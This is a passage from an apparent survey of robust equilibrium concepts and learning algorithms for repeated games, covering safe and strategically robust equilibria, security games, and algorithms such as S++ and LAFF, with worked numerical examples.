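The oldest of these concepts is trembling-hand perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. It keeps only equilibria in which each player's strategy would still be a best response if the others made mistakes with some tiny probability. Suppose two committee members both want a proposal to pass, and it needs both votes. Both voting no is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can change the result alone. That equilibrium isn't trembling-hand perfect, because voting yes is better if there is any chance that the other member votes yes by accident.

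Selten's test allows the mistakes to be as rare as necessary, so it protects against very little. In the traffic game, maintaining speed is the best response as long as the family crosses less than 2.2% of the time. The equilibrium therefore passes the test, although maintaining speed would be a bad choice if a careless family crossed in one encounter out of twenty.

*Robust Game Theory* (2006), by Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas, models players who know only a set of possible payoffs and have no probabilities for them. Each player chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff over that set, given what the others do. Later versions of the model use a set of probability distributions over the payoffs instead.

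This protects a player who has misjudged the payoffs, but not one who has misjudged the other players' behaviour. Suppose the car knows only that a full-speed collision would cost it between 50 and 500. If it takes for granted that the family waits, there is no collision, and it still maintains its speed. (The term "robust equilibrium" has other meanings too. Lotidis, Bambos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust equilibria in continuous games*, use it for a Nash equilibrium that survives any small change in the payoffs.)

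### Safe equilibrium

Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, deals with doubt about behaviour directly. The opponent plays a best response for itself with probability $1-q$, and with probability $q$ does whatever hurts the player most. If the opponent has no such doubts about the player, the player's strategy $x$ solves

$$\max_x \; (1-q)\,u(x,y) + q\min_{y'} u(x,y'),$$

where $y$ is the opponent's own best response to $x$. This is the restricted Nash response from an earlier section, except that the opponent model is now an assumption of rationality. In the full two-player definition, each player can have its own level of doubt. Despite the similar name, a safe equilibrium strategy is not the same as an epsilon-safe strategy.

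Ganzfried treats the hostile part as the play of a sane opponent who may value the outcomes differently from what the player supposes, or may have computed a different equilibrium. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. Both lose 10 if neither swerves, and both get 0 if both swerve. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each swerves 90% of the time. A player who thinks there is more than a 10% chance of facing a hostile opponent should always swerve, which is the security strategy.

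A safe equilibrium exists in every finite game, but finding one is generally at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact method took an average of 0.7 seconds for games with two players and 20 actions each, and nearly eight minutes for games with three players and five actions each.

### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, combine two features of human behaviour. Their players make mistakes, as in the quantal response model, and dislike the risk that comes from the other players' choices. In one version, a player values strategy $x$ against an opponent's strategy $y$ at

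$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\Big(\sum_j y_j\, e^{-\tau u(x,j)}\Big),$$

where $\tau$ measures risk aversion. When $\tau$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary expected payoff. As $\tau$ grows, the worst possible outcome counts for more and more. The formula is equivalent to facing an imaginary adversary who can change the opponent's strategy but pays a penalty for moving it away from $y$.

Suppose the family crosses only once in a thousand encounters. The car's average payoff is then 9.94 if it maintains speed and 8.99 if it slows down. With $\tau = 0.1$, the risk-adjusted values are 6.6 and 9.0, so the car prefers to slow down.

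The main attraction of this concept is that it can be easy to compute. In a two-player game, simple no-regret methods find an equilibrium if

$$\epsilon_1\epsilon_2 \ge \xi_1\xi_2,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the weight player $i$ puts on staying random, and $\xi_i$ gets smaller as the player becomes more risk-averse. The condition doesn't involve the payoffs at all. If the players are noisy and cautious enough, the method works in every game of this kind, whereas nobody has a fast general method for finding Nash equilibria.

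Mazumdar and colleagues report that equilibria within this range can match average human play to within 1% in 13 laboratory games. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the games were variants of matching pennies, where average play comes down to one frequency per player, and the model has four adjustable parameters to fit those two frequencies. A stronger test would fit the parameters on some games and use them to predict play in the others.

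Later work extends the approach to longer and larger games. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) covers two-player games with no fixed end, as long as the players don't give too much weight to the distant future. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) prove that small errors in estimated payoffs change these strategies only slightly, whereas such errors can lead to a completely different Nash equilibrium. Their agents also performed better than Nash-based agents when paired with partners they had not trained with.

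### Strategically robust equilibrium

Lanzetti and colleagues don't model why others might depart from equilibrium. Each player expects the others to play their equilibrium strategies, but prepares for any behaviour within a certain distance of them. The set of behaviours within that distance is the ambiguity set. If $\bar y$ is the opponent's equilibrium strategy and $\rho$ is the robustness level, the player's strategy $\bar x$ must solve

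$$\max_x \; \min_{y \,:\, W(\bar y,y)\le\rho} u(x,y),$$

and the same must hold for the opponent. At $\rho = 0$ this is a Nash equilibrium. When $\rho$ is large enough for the set to include every strategy, it becomes a pair of security strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, where the two coincide, $\rho$ makes no difference.

The distance $W$ comes from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one pile of earth into the shape of another. Here the earth is probability:

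$$W(\bar y,y) = \min_{\gamma\ge 0} \sum_{j,k} \gamma_{jk}\,d(j,k).$$

The plan $\gamma$ gives how much probability moves from action $j$ to action $k$. The amounts leaving each action must add up to its probability under $\bar y$, and the amounts arriving must add up to its probability under $y$. The distance between the two actions is $d(j,k)$. If this is 1 for every pair of different actions, the distance between $\bar y$ and $y$ is the share of probability that has to move, so a robustness level of 0.1 allows for an opponent who does something else 10% of the time.

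Other costs reflect that some departures are more plausible than others. Suppose the family expects the car to stop. With equal costs, crossing remains the family's best choice up to a robustness level of 0.10. If going from stopping to full speed counts as twice as big a change as going from stopping to decelerating, the limit doubles to 0.20. The choice of costs therefore also determines how cautious the players will be.

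An optimal-transport set can include actions that the opponent never takes in equilibrium, and the car needs to prepare for these actions. Sets based on some common measures of distance, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, exclude them. The risk-aversion formula above also uses this divergence as its penalty, but the exclusion matters less there because quantal response gives every action some probability.

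A strategically robust equilibrium exists under the same conditions as a Nash equilibrium. A player's worst-case payoff changes continuously as the others' strategies change, and mixing two strategies guarantees at least the average of what each guarantees alone. Given these two properties, a fixed-point theorem proves that an equilibrium exists, much as in Nash's proof.

The computation looks harder, because the ambiguity set contains infinitely many strategies. The solution is to let the imaginary adversary change any of the opponent's actions at a price of $\lambda$ per unit of distance, and then find the price that gives the true worst case:

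$$\min_{y \,:\, W(\bar y,y)\le\rho} u(x,y) = \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda\rho + \sum_j \bar y_j \min_k\big[u(x,k)+\lambda d(j,k)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a car that maintains speed while the family is supposed to wait, the correct penalty on $\rho$ is 60, the difference between 10 and −50, so the worst case is $10-60\rho$. With this formula, each player's best response can be found by solving a linear program, and methods for finding Nash equilibria in two-player games also work here.

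Lanzetti and colleagues prove that the problem is in the same complexity class as finding a Nash equilibrium, so robustness doesn't make it fundamentally harder. But Nash equilibria are already hard to find in large games. The sum also runs over every combination of the other players' actions, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as players are added.

### The car and the family

With equal costs, the traffic game is simple enough to solve by hand. If the family is supposed to wait, the car's worst-case payoff is $10-60\rho$ for maintaining speed, $9-14\rho$ for decelerating and 0 for stopping. If the car is supposed to stop, the family's worst-case payoff is $10-110\rho$ for crossing and −1 for waiting. Comparing these payoffs gives the values of $\rho$ at which the equilibria change.

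| Equilibrium | Robustness levels, by hand | Robustness levels, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain speed, wait | Up to 0.022 | Up to 0.03 |
| Stop, cross | Up to 0.10 | Up to 0.11 |
| Decelerate, wait | 0.022 to 0.643 | 0.03 to 0.65 |
| Stop, wait | Above 0.643 | From about 0.66 |

The mixed equilibrium also disappears at 0.10. The published figures are slightly higher (0.11 in this case), probably because the solver ran at intervals. From 0.11 to 0.65, the only equilibrium is for the car to decelerate and the family to wait.

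If the family does wait, decelerating lowers the car's payoff by a tenth. If one family in ten crosses, the car averages 7.6 by decelerating and 4 by maintaining speed. If one in five crosses, the averages are 6.2 and −2.

Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would slow down too, but they don't test this. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* compared four game-theoretic models of such encounters and found that people's behaviour didn't fit Nash equilibrium. A robust equilibrium might fit better, but this result doesn't show that it does. The game also treats the encounter as a single choice; a later section covers collision avoidance by vehicles that keep adjusting to one another.

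### Does safe equilibrium protect against unexpected play?

Lanzetti and colleagues object that safe equilibrium cannot provide robustness against play outside the equilibrium and that, with more than two players, it needs an artificial "main" player.

Ganzfried's definition doesn't support the first criticism, at least in the form he recommends for an agent choosing its own strategy. In that form, only the agent doubts the other player. The strategy $x$ maximises the formula given earlier, whose second term is the worst that any opponent could do. If the opponent behaves as predicted with probability $1-q$ and does anything else otherwise, the agent's expected payoff can't fall below the maximum of that formula, so $x$ protects the agent against unexpected play.

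In the traffic game, if both sides doubt each other by the same amount $q$, every pure equilibrium in the table above is also what the rational players do in a safe equilibrium, and the limits, worked out by hand, are the same. This is because "does something else with probability $q$" and "lies within distance $q$" describe the same set when the expected behaviour is a single action and all switches between actions count as the same distance.

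The criticism has more force when both players have doubts. The hostile part of the opponent then does the most damage to the player's whole strategy, including the part in which the player is assumed to be hostile. That may not be the worst case for the part the player intends to use, so the simple guarantee can fail. Strategically robust equilibrium avoids this problem. It can also allow for small departures being more likely than large ones, and it covers several opponents who change their behaviour together.

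The second criticism is accurate, since Ganzfried's definition for three or more players singles out player 1. Someone designing a single car or bidding program has an obvious main player, but the asymmetry is a drawback for an economist who wants to predict what a whole market will do.

### When caution makes everyone better off

Robustness normally lowers a player's payoff when nothing goes wrong. In several games, though, Lanzetti and colleagues found that both players earned more when both were cautious, even if neither departed from equilibrium. In their inspection game, a worker chooses whether to work or shirk and a manager chooses whether to inspect. The worker's payoff is listed first.

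| | Manager inspects | Manager doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker shirks | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Worker works | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks and the manager inspects, each half the time. A cautious worker acts as if the probability of inspection were $\rho$ higher than it is. The manager can therefore inspect less often without tempting the worker to shirk more. A cautious manager likewise overestimates shirking, so the worker has to shirk less to keep the manager from inspecting every time. For $\rho$ up to 0.5, the probabilities of shirking and inspection both fall to $0.5-\rho$.

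| Robustness level | Chance of shirking | Chance of inspection | Worker's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5.00 | −2.50 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 40% | 5.40 | −1.40 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 5.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 5.40 | 3.10 |
| Above 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | 0 |

Beyond 0.5, the manager inspects a worker who never shirks. The manager's payoff approaches 5 just below that level and then drops to 0.

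The gain depends on each side knowing that the other is cautious. A manager who doesn't know that the worker is cautious has no reason to inspect less. If inspections stay at 50%, the worker earns 5 whether cautious or not.

Whether robustness raises payoffs also depends on which equilibrium one uses for comparison. In another of their examples, two people each decide whether to contribute to something that needs only one contribution. It is worth 1 to each of them, and contributing costs 0.4. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each contributes 60% of the time and earns 0.6. At a robustness level of 0.2, each contributes 80% of the time and earns 0.64, for a total of 1.28. But the game also has two pure equilibria, in which one person contributes and the other doesn't, and these give a total of 1.6. They survive up to a robustness level of 0.4, although Dörfler calls them fragile. Beyond that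 level, both people contribute, and the second contribution is wasted.

Caution can also destroy cooperation. The firm in the first section could make a part itself and earn 1, or order it and earn 3 if the supplier delivered. At robustness levels above two thirds, it makes the part itself. It then earns 2 less than it would have if the supplier had delivered, and the supplier loses the order. In simple cases like this one, caution tends to help the other players when the risky action would have hurt them, as shirking does, and to harm them when it would have benefited them.

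Caution that benefits every player can still harm people outside the game. In the same study, competing firms that feared overproduction by their rivals all produced less and made higher profits. With two firms and one market, caution has the same effect as a higher production cost. If the profit on each unit is 12 minus the firms' total output, each firm produces 4 units and earns a profit of 16 in the Nash equilibrium. At a robustness level of 3, each produces 3 units and earns 18, the same as in a cartel, and customers pay 2 more per unit than in the Nash equilibrium.

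Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games*, simulated 100 electric-car drivers who each needed 9 kilowatt-hours between 5 p.m. and 10 a.m. and paid more when total demand was high. The drivers guarded against errors in predicted total demand, so they didn't need to predict one another individually. When demand unexpectedly jumped for two hours, moderate robustness lowered both the average cost and the worst cost. At a robustness level of 4 kilowatts per car, the drivers spread their charging almost evenly and no longer took advantage of the overnight dip in other demand.

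In a second set-up, the price was constant until 1 a.m. and proportional to demand from 2 a.m. Ordinary drivers crowded into the later hours because each ignored how much this raised the price for everyone else. A robustness level of 1.2 reduced this crowding just enough to minimise the total cost. Feik and colleagues leave open when, in general, caution has this effect.

### Opponents who watch before they act

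In the games so far, all players choose at the same time. A security service usually has to commit first, because its patrols repeat for months and an attacker can watch them before choosing a target. Researchers model this as a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender sets the probability of guarding each target, and the attacker sees these probabilities and picks the target that is best for the attacker.

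One of Ganzfried's examples, in which a defender can guard one of three targets, shows what difference the order of moves makes. In his version, both sides choose simultaneously. The last row of the table shows the best the defender can do by committing first, with the attacker choosing target 2.

| Defender's strategy | Chance of guarding 1, 2, 3 | Payoff if the attack is on 1 | On 2 | On 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
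| Nash equilibrium | 31%, 47%, 22% | −3.06 | 0.40 | −0.68 |
| Safe equilibrium, $q$ from 0.31 to 0.57 | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 | 0.10 | −1.77 |
| Security strategy | 61%, 1%, 37% | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Best commitment | 0%, 54%, 46% | −6.85 | 0.62 | 3.62 |

With simultaneous choices, the defender also averages −0.96 in the Nash equilibrium. The security strategy guarantees the same amount against any attacker, so here the defender can play it safe without lowering that average. If the attacker observes the defender's strategy before choosing a target, the defender can use the attacker's interests to steer the attack toward target 2 and average 0.62.

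That plan is fragile because targets 1 and 2 are equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender loses 6.85 if the attacker chooses target 1. If the attacker chooses target 1 more than about 21% of the time, the defender would have done better with the security strategy. Moving some of the guarding from target 2 to target 3 makes the plan more robust. Requiring target 2 to be worth at least 1 more to the attacker than any other target lowers the defender's payoff to 0.38, but the plan then works even if the attacker makes moderate errors of judgement.

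James Pita and colleagues used this idea in 2010. In their method, the defender prepares for any attack that is nearly as good for the attacker as the best one. The method also assumes that people who have seen only a few patrols tend to think all targets are about equally well guarded. They tested it with 218 people, who played attackers in games based on security at Los Angeles airport. The defender earned more by allowing for both kinds of error than by assuming a perfect attacker.

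Researchers then disagreed about whether a defender should predict attackers' mistakes or limit the damage those mistakes can do. In 2011, Rong Yang and colleagues got better results by assuming quantal response. Pita's group replied in 2012 with a method that doesn't predict mistakes, but ensures that a small mistake by the attacker can cause the defender only a small extra loss. It did at least as well as the quantal response method in more than 90% of 104 test games. In 2013, Thanh Nguyen and colleagues found in experiments with 547 people that prediction worked better once the model accounted for how people weigh a target's risks and rewards. The ranking of the two approaches changed as behavioural models improved, which suggests that robustness is most useful when data on attackers is poor.

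Several agencies have used such methods. Los Angeles airport began using one to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols in 2007, the US Federal Air Marshal Service followed in 2009, and the Coast Guard began using a version based on quantal response in Boston in 2011. These deployments show that the schedules are practical, but provide little evidence about whether they prevent attacks. Attacks on airports and ports are so rare that no before-and-after comparison could detect an effect, so evaluators relied largely on simulations, expert opinion and mock attackers.

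Poaching is common enough to measure. In field tests reported by Lily Xu and colleagues in 2020, rangers in Uganda and Cambodia found more signs of poaching in areas a model had rated high-risk. The tests evaluated the predictions more than the game theory, and didn't establish whether poachers would adapt to the new patrols. The main laboratory experiments are more than a decade old, and later work has focused more on learning from patrol records. The case for strategically robust equilibrium still rests on computed examples.

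### Who sets the robustness level

To choose a robustness level for a single agent, the designer can start from how often others have behaved unexpectedly. If 5 families in 200 crossed when they should have waited, the observed rate is 2.5% and a 95% confidence interval extends to about 6%, so 0.06 would be a reasonable level. The level often doesn't need to be exact. In the traffic game, the car should decelerate at any level between 0.022 and 0.643, so the designer only needs to be confident that the right level is in that range.

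Ganzfried suggests basing the level on beliefs about the opponent and knowledge of the field, and says that designers may prefer higher levels where lives are at risk. Choosing a higher level for that reason risks counting the harm of a collision twice. The payoffs already include that harm, which is why a 2.2% chance of crossing is enough to make the car slow down. A higher level makes sense if the estimate of the other side's behaviour is unreliable, or if the payoffs understate the harm.

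Setting robustness levels for a whole group is harder, because what benefits the group may not benefit each member. In the inspection game, each player benefits from its own caution, provided the other knows about it. If only the worker is cautious, the worker earns $5+5\rho$ and the manager still gets −2.5. In the market with two firms, a firm that is cautious alone loses profit to its rival. If only one firm adopts a robustness level of 3, it produces 2 units and its rival produces 5. The cautious firm's profit falls from 16 to 10, while its rival's rises to 25.

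Electric-car drivers face a similar temptation. In the second charging example, when total cost is at its minimum, electricity costs half as much in the later hours as in the earlier ones. A driver who stopped being cautious could save money by moving all charging to the later hours, as long as few others did the same. A grid operator might therefore want a caution level of 1.2 built into every charger, but drivers who can change the setting have a reason to lower it.

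## Cooperating with strangers without being exploited

When the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, an agent's habits affect how others treat it. An agent that always chooses its best response to what the other side does can teach the other side to behave badly. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) illustrates this with a version of Chicken. The row player's payoff comes first.

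| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Dare | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the column player dares in every round, whatever the row player does. The row player earns 0.25 by yielding and 0 by daring, so an agent that learns a best response will yield. This earns it only its security value, which it could have guaranteed without learning, while the column player earns 1. If the two took turns daring, each would average 0.625. To get the column player to take turns, the row player has to make constant daring unprofitable, which means sometimes daring as well and earning 0.

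### Leaders and followers

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, divided strategies for repeated games into followers and leaders. A follower treats the other player's behaviour as fixed and learns a best response to it. A leader behaves in such a way that a follower's best response suits the leader. They tested two leaders:

- Bully finds the action that pays it most once a follower has responded, and repeats that action forever. In Chicken, it always dares.
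- Godfather chooses a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security values. It plays its half as long as the other player does the same. After a deviation, it holds the other player to its security value until that player returns to the deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is tit-for-tat.

The followers used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff. Against them, Bully averaged 3.37 in a version of Chicken with payoffs from 1 to 3.5, but got only 1.20 in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In the same prisoner's dilemma, Godfather got 2.95 against a follower that kept a record of its own last move, but 1.38 against one that didn't, because that follower couldn't link the punishment to the move that triggered it.

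### Three criteria for a learning agent

A designer who doesn't know whether the agent will meet leaders, followers or something else needs a standard to aim for. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed three requirements, which the agent should come close to meeting after a reasonably short learning period:

- Against any opponent in a chosen target class, it earns as much as a best response would.
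- Against a copy of itself, it earns at least what it would get in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.
- Against anyone at all, it earns at least its security value.

An agent can meet all three criteria and still be easy to exploit, since yielding is the best response to a bully. Powers and Shoham's first algorithm always yielded to bullies, and they noted that it therefore missed the better outcome in games like Chicken.

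The first criterion also depends heavily on the target class. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, considered opponents whose moves depend only on the last few rounds, and showed that no agent can guarantee a best response to all of them. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. One possible opponent always cooperates, and another plays grim trigger, cooperating until the agent defects and then defecting forever.

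The best response to the unconditional cooperator is to defect every time, which earns 4 a round, and the best response to grim trigger is to cooperate every time, which earns 3. The two opponents behave identically until the agent defects. If the opponent is grim trigger, the agent can't earn more than 1 in any later round. If the agent never defects, it earns 3 a round against both, 1 less than it could earn against the unconditional cooperator.

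One remedy is to exclude such opponents from the target class. It is enough to require that opponents either respond only to the agent's recent moves, and not to their own, or take every action with some positive probability, so that mutual retaliation cannot last forever. The other remedy is to compare the agent's earnings with the most it could still earn after an unlucky start. Even with these remedies, learning can be slow, because an opponent that remembers the agent's last ten moves in a two-action game can respond differently to each of 1,024 histories.

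### Manipulator and S++

Powers and Shoham designed an algorithm called Manipulator to meet the criteria for this wider class. It starts with a Godfather-style offer. If the opponent's play fits a rule based on recent rounds, Manipulator switches to a best response to that rule. Otherwise, it keeps making the offer if the offer has worked, and falls back on a default learning method if it hasn't. Whenever its average payoff drops below its security value, it plays its security strategy. In self-play tests on a wide range of games, it did better than any of the other algorithms.

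Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, took a more flexible approach with an algorithm called S++, which chooses from a long list of strategies. In a block-sharing game described in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, the list includes bullying the partner, taking turns, being bullied and playing the security strategy. Each strategy has a potential, the most it could reasonably be expected to earn. S++ also has an aspiration level, which starts at the highest potential and moves gradually toward what the agent is earning. S++ chooses only among strategies whose potential is at least the aspiration level.

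In the Chicken game above, S++ would start by daring, with an aspiration of 1. If the other player dared too, both would earn 0, and with Crandall's settings the aspiration would fall below 0.625 after 47 rounds. S++ could then offer to take turns.

Having many deals to offer also made S++ less dependent on accurate information. In tournaments over 50 random games, Manipulator earned substantially less when players misjudged each other's payoffs, while S++ earned only slightly less.

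In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) compared 25 algorithms on six measures, in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. S++ came first or second on every measure at every game length. But when paired with Bully in Chicken, S++ learned to be bullied. Bullying generally earned high payoffs, and in the longest games Bully tied with S++ for the highest average payoff.

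### How LAFF works

DiGiovanni and Tewari tried to keep this adaptability without rewarding bullies. Their algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), assumes that both players know all the payoffs and can see a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, which lets them take turns without talking. It aims to do well against the following kinds of opponent:

| Opponent | Behaviour | LAFF's benchmark in Chicken |
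|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on the last few rounds | Whatever a best response earns |
| Unconditional follower | Learns a best response once LAFF settles on a rule | 1 |
| Conditional follower | Does the same, but only if it can get its fair share | 0.625 |
| Adversarial | May do anything | 0.25 |

LAFF's idea of a fair bargain is the one that makes the smaller of the two players' gains as large as possible. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the average payoffs and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the security values, it solves

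$$\max_{(u_1,u_2)} \min(u_1-s_1,\; u_2-s_2).$$

In Chicken, the solution is to take turns, which gives each player 0.375 more than its security value.

The bargain must also be enforceable. Suppose the opponent can gain at most $r$ by breaking it once, and LAFF can then hold the opponent to its security value for $K$ rounds. LAFF requires

$$K u_2 \ge K s_2 + r + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin, and it uses the shortest punishment that works. In Powers and Shoham's prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 and then loses 2 for each round of punishment. One round is therefore enough, and LAFF's way of enforcing the bargain is tit-for-tat. Chicken needs no separate punishment, because an opponent who dares when it is LAFF's turn gets 0 instead of 0.25.

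LAFF works through a fixed list of strategies, starting with those that could earn the most:

| Step | Strategy | Target in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn a best response | 1 |
| 2 | Bully the opponent | 1 |
| 3 | Learn a best response | 0.625 |
| 4 | Enforce the fair bargain | 0.625 |
| 5 | Learn a best response | 0.25 |
| 6 | Play the security strategy | None |

At regular intervals, LAFF checks whether its average payoff in the current step is below the target minus an allowance for bad luck and slow learning. If it is, LAFF moves to the next step and never goes back. The allowance shrinks as the step goes on. Because of step 2, LAFF bullies any opponent that gives in. Against fictitious play, for example, it should end up daring in every round of Chicken and earning 1.

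LAFF runs two further tests for exploitation. If it earns clearly less than a fairness threshold (LAFF's own fair share in the experiments) during a learning step, it enforces the fair bargain for the rest of that step and in any later learning step. In step 6, it enforces the fair bargain for the rest of the game if the opponent is earning more than its own fair share.

For example, an opponent might always dare. In step 1, LAFF learns to yield, finds that it is earning only 0.25, and starts taking turns instead. The opponent now earns 1 when LAFF yields and 0 when LAFF dares, an average of 0.5. LAFF averages 0.125, misses every target and moves down the list. In step 6 it yields, detects that the opponent is earning 1, and returns to taking turns permanently. In the long run, the opponent averages 0.5, although it could have averaged 0.625 by taking turns too.

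LAFF also earns 0.125 less per round than it would by giving in. If the opponent begins to cooperate after 300 rounds of turn-taking, LAFF makes up that loss in the next 100.

### What the theorem promises

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's regret against each type of opponent (its shortfall from the benchmark for that type) grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. They also prove a result about bullies, which here are bounded-memory opponents that keep LAFF clearly below its fairness threshold and would earn more than a fair share against LAFF's security strategy. If a fair bargain is enforceable, a bully's regret measured against any payoff above its fair share grows in proportion to $T$, so a bully can't average more than its fair share in the long run.

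LAFF's regret guarantee doesn't cover bounded-memory opponents against whom LAFF can't reach its threshold, or adversarial opponents who do too well against its security strategy. These exclusions are unavoidable because LAFF can't both punish such opponents and guarantee low regret against them.

The guarantee is also loose over realistic periods. With two actions per player, one round of memory and 200,000 rounds, the published bound is about a quarter of the payoff range per round, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

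### LAFF against other algorithms

In the experiments, LAFF and seven other algorithms played one another in 11 games, with 50 trials of each pairing. The table averages the published results over both player positions.

| Algorithm | Earns against Bully | Bully earns | Earns against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| S++ | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Manipulator | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
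| LAFF | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Bully | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

By resisting Bully, LAFF earned about 0.11 less per round than S++ did, and Bully earned about 0.20 less than it did against S++. LAFF and S++ did equally well when each played a copy of itself.

The best choice against LAFF was LAFF itself, though M-Qubed, another reinforcement learner, scored only 0.01 to 0.02 less. Bully paired with Q-learning was also an equilibrium, so two users who both chose Bully, each hoping the other would choose Q-learning, could both end up with 0.46. In a simulation where successful algorithms became more common, LAFF took over the whole population on average. However, the simulation scored each algorithm by the lower of its average results in the two player positions, which favours algorithms designed to share gains equally.

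LAFF's regret levelled off in most games, but in three it kept growing steadily against Q-learning and a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the allowances in the switching tests are hard to set because they depend on unknown quantities.

### When two fair agents disagree

Two agents can both aim for a fair deal and still disagree about which split is fair. Suppose two machines share a resource. A turn is worth 1 to the first and 0.5 to the second, and is wasted if both claim it. LAFF's rule equalises their gains, so the first machine gets one turn in three and both average 0.33. Crandall's version of Godfather instead maximises the product of the gains, so each machine gets half the turns and they average 0.5 and 0.25.

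If the second machine runs LAFF and the first insists on half the turns, LAFF can get only 0.25, so it classifies the first machine as a bully. If each machine then claims at random the share its own rule counts as fair, both average 0.17, less than either rule would give them.

A lower fairness threshold would let LAFF accept the 0.25, but real bullies could then also force it to settle for that amount. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed threshold may prevent cooperation with agents that have other reasonable standards of fairness.

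Communication may be a better solution. In Crandall and colleagues' first study with people, S++ and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. They then added a system for sending and interpreting short messages before each round. In the final study, with 66 participants, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether people played each other or the machine.

### The cost of punishment

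Refusing an unfair deal can leave a player worse off when the deal is better than nothing. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) studies "zero-determinant" strategies and their extensions, which let one player fix a relationship between the two players' payoffs whatever the other does. Some of these strategies guarantee equal payoffs, but others are extortionate.

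For example, suppose an extortionist in Powers and Shoham's prisoner's dilemma cooperates five times in seven after the other player cooperates, and never after the other player defects. In the long run, the extortionist's average payoff exceeds 1 by twice as much as the other player's. The other player's best reply is to cooperate every round, which earns them 2.14 a round while the extortionist earns 3.29. If the other player uses tit-for-tat, as LAFF would to enforce its bargain, both end up defecting forever and earning 1 a round.

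The main argument for accepting this loss is that people won't deploy an extortionist if they know it will meet LAFF. The argument works only if they do know, or if the extortionist can learn. Against a fixed program whose owner never checks the results, punishment reduces LAFF's payoff for no benefit. LAFF also punishes players who hurt it without gaining anything themselves. DiGiovanni and Tewari reply that nobody has a reason to use such a strategy, but a stranger's program may be badly written.

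A player can sometimes punish another with less loss to itself. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looks for behaviour that punishes the other player enough while reducing the punisher's own payoff as little as possible. In Chicken, an agent that dared at random in 40% of rounds would limit an opponent that always dares to 0.6, still less than the fair share, and would itself earn 0.15 instead of 0.125.

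### Accidents

A mistaken defection looks the same as a deliberate one. If every move in Powers and Shoham's prisoner's dilemma has a 1% chance of being a mistake, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. They average a payoff of 2 a round instead of 3, because each mistake sets off a chain of retaliation that only another mistake can end.

Forgiving some defections solves most of the problem. If both players ignore one defection in ten, they average about 2.8 per round, while someone who always defects against such a player earns about 1.3. LAFF's tests for exploitation use averages over many rounds, so a single slip won't trigger them. But once LAFF is enforcing a bargain that needs punishment, it punishes every deviation.

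### Opponents outside the list

LAFF's guarantees cover only the opponents it was designed for. DiGiovanni and Tewari argue that many of the best algorithms are leaders, followers or a combination of the two, and that designers can add strategies for other types of opponent.

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that no algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with adaptive partners without restrictive assumptions about how those partners behave. Cooperation is easier when the same designer, or two who have agreed on a plan, can build both agents. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) identifies a range of outcomes that two algorithms can reach together while keeping their regret guarantees against everyone else.

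### Shaping how others learn

Another approach, called opponent shaping, is to assume that the other player is learning and try to influence what it learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes two main types. In the first, which began with a 2018 method called LOLA, the agent calculates how its actions will change the opponent's next learning update. It needs to know the opponent's learning rule, its estimates are noisy, and it considers only the immediate effect. In the second, the agent observes how opponents change over many interactions and learns which behaviour leads them to act in ways that benefit it. It can therefore plan further ahead without knowing the learning rule.

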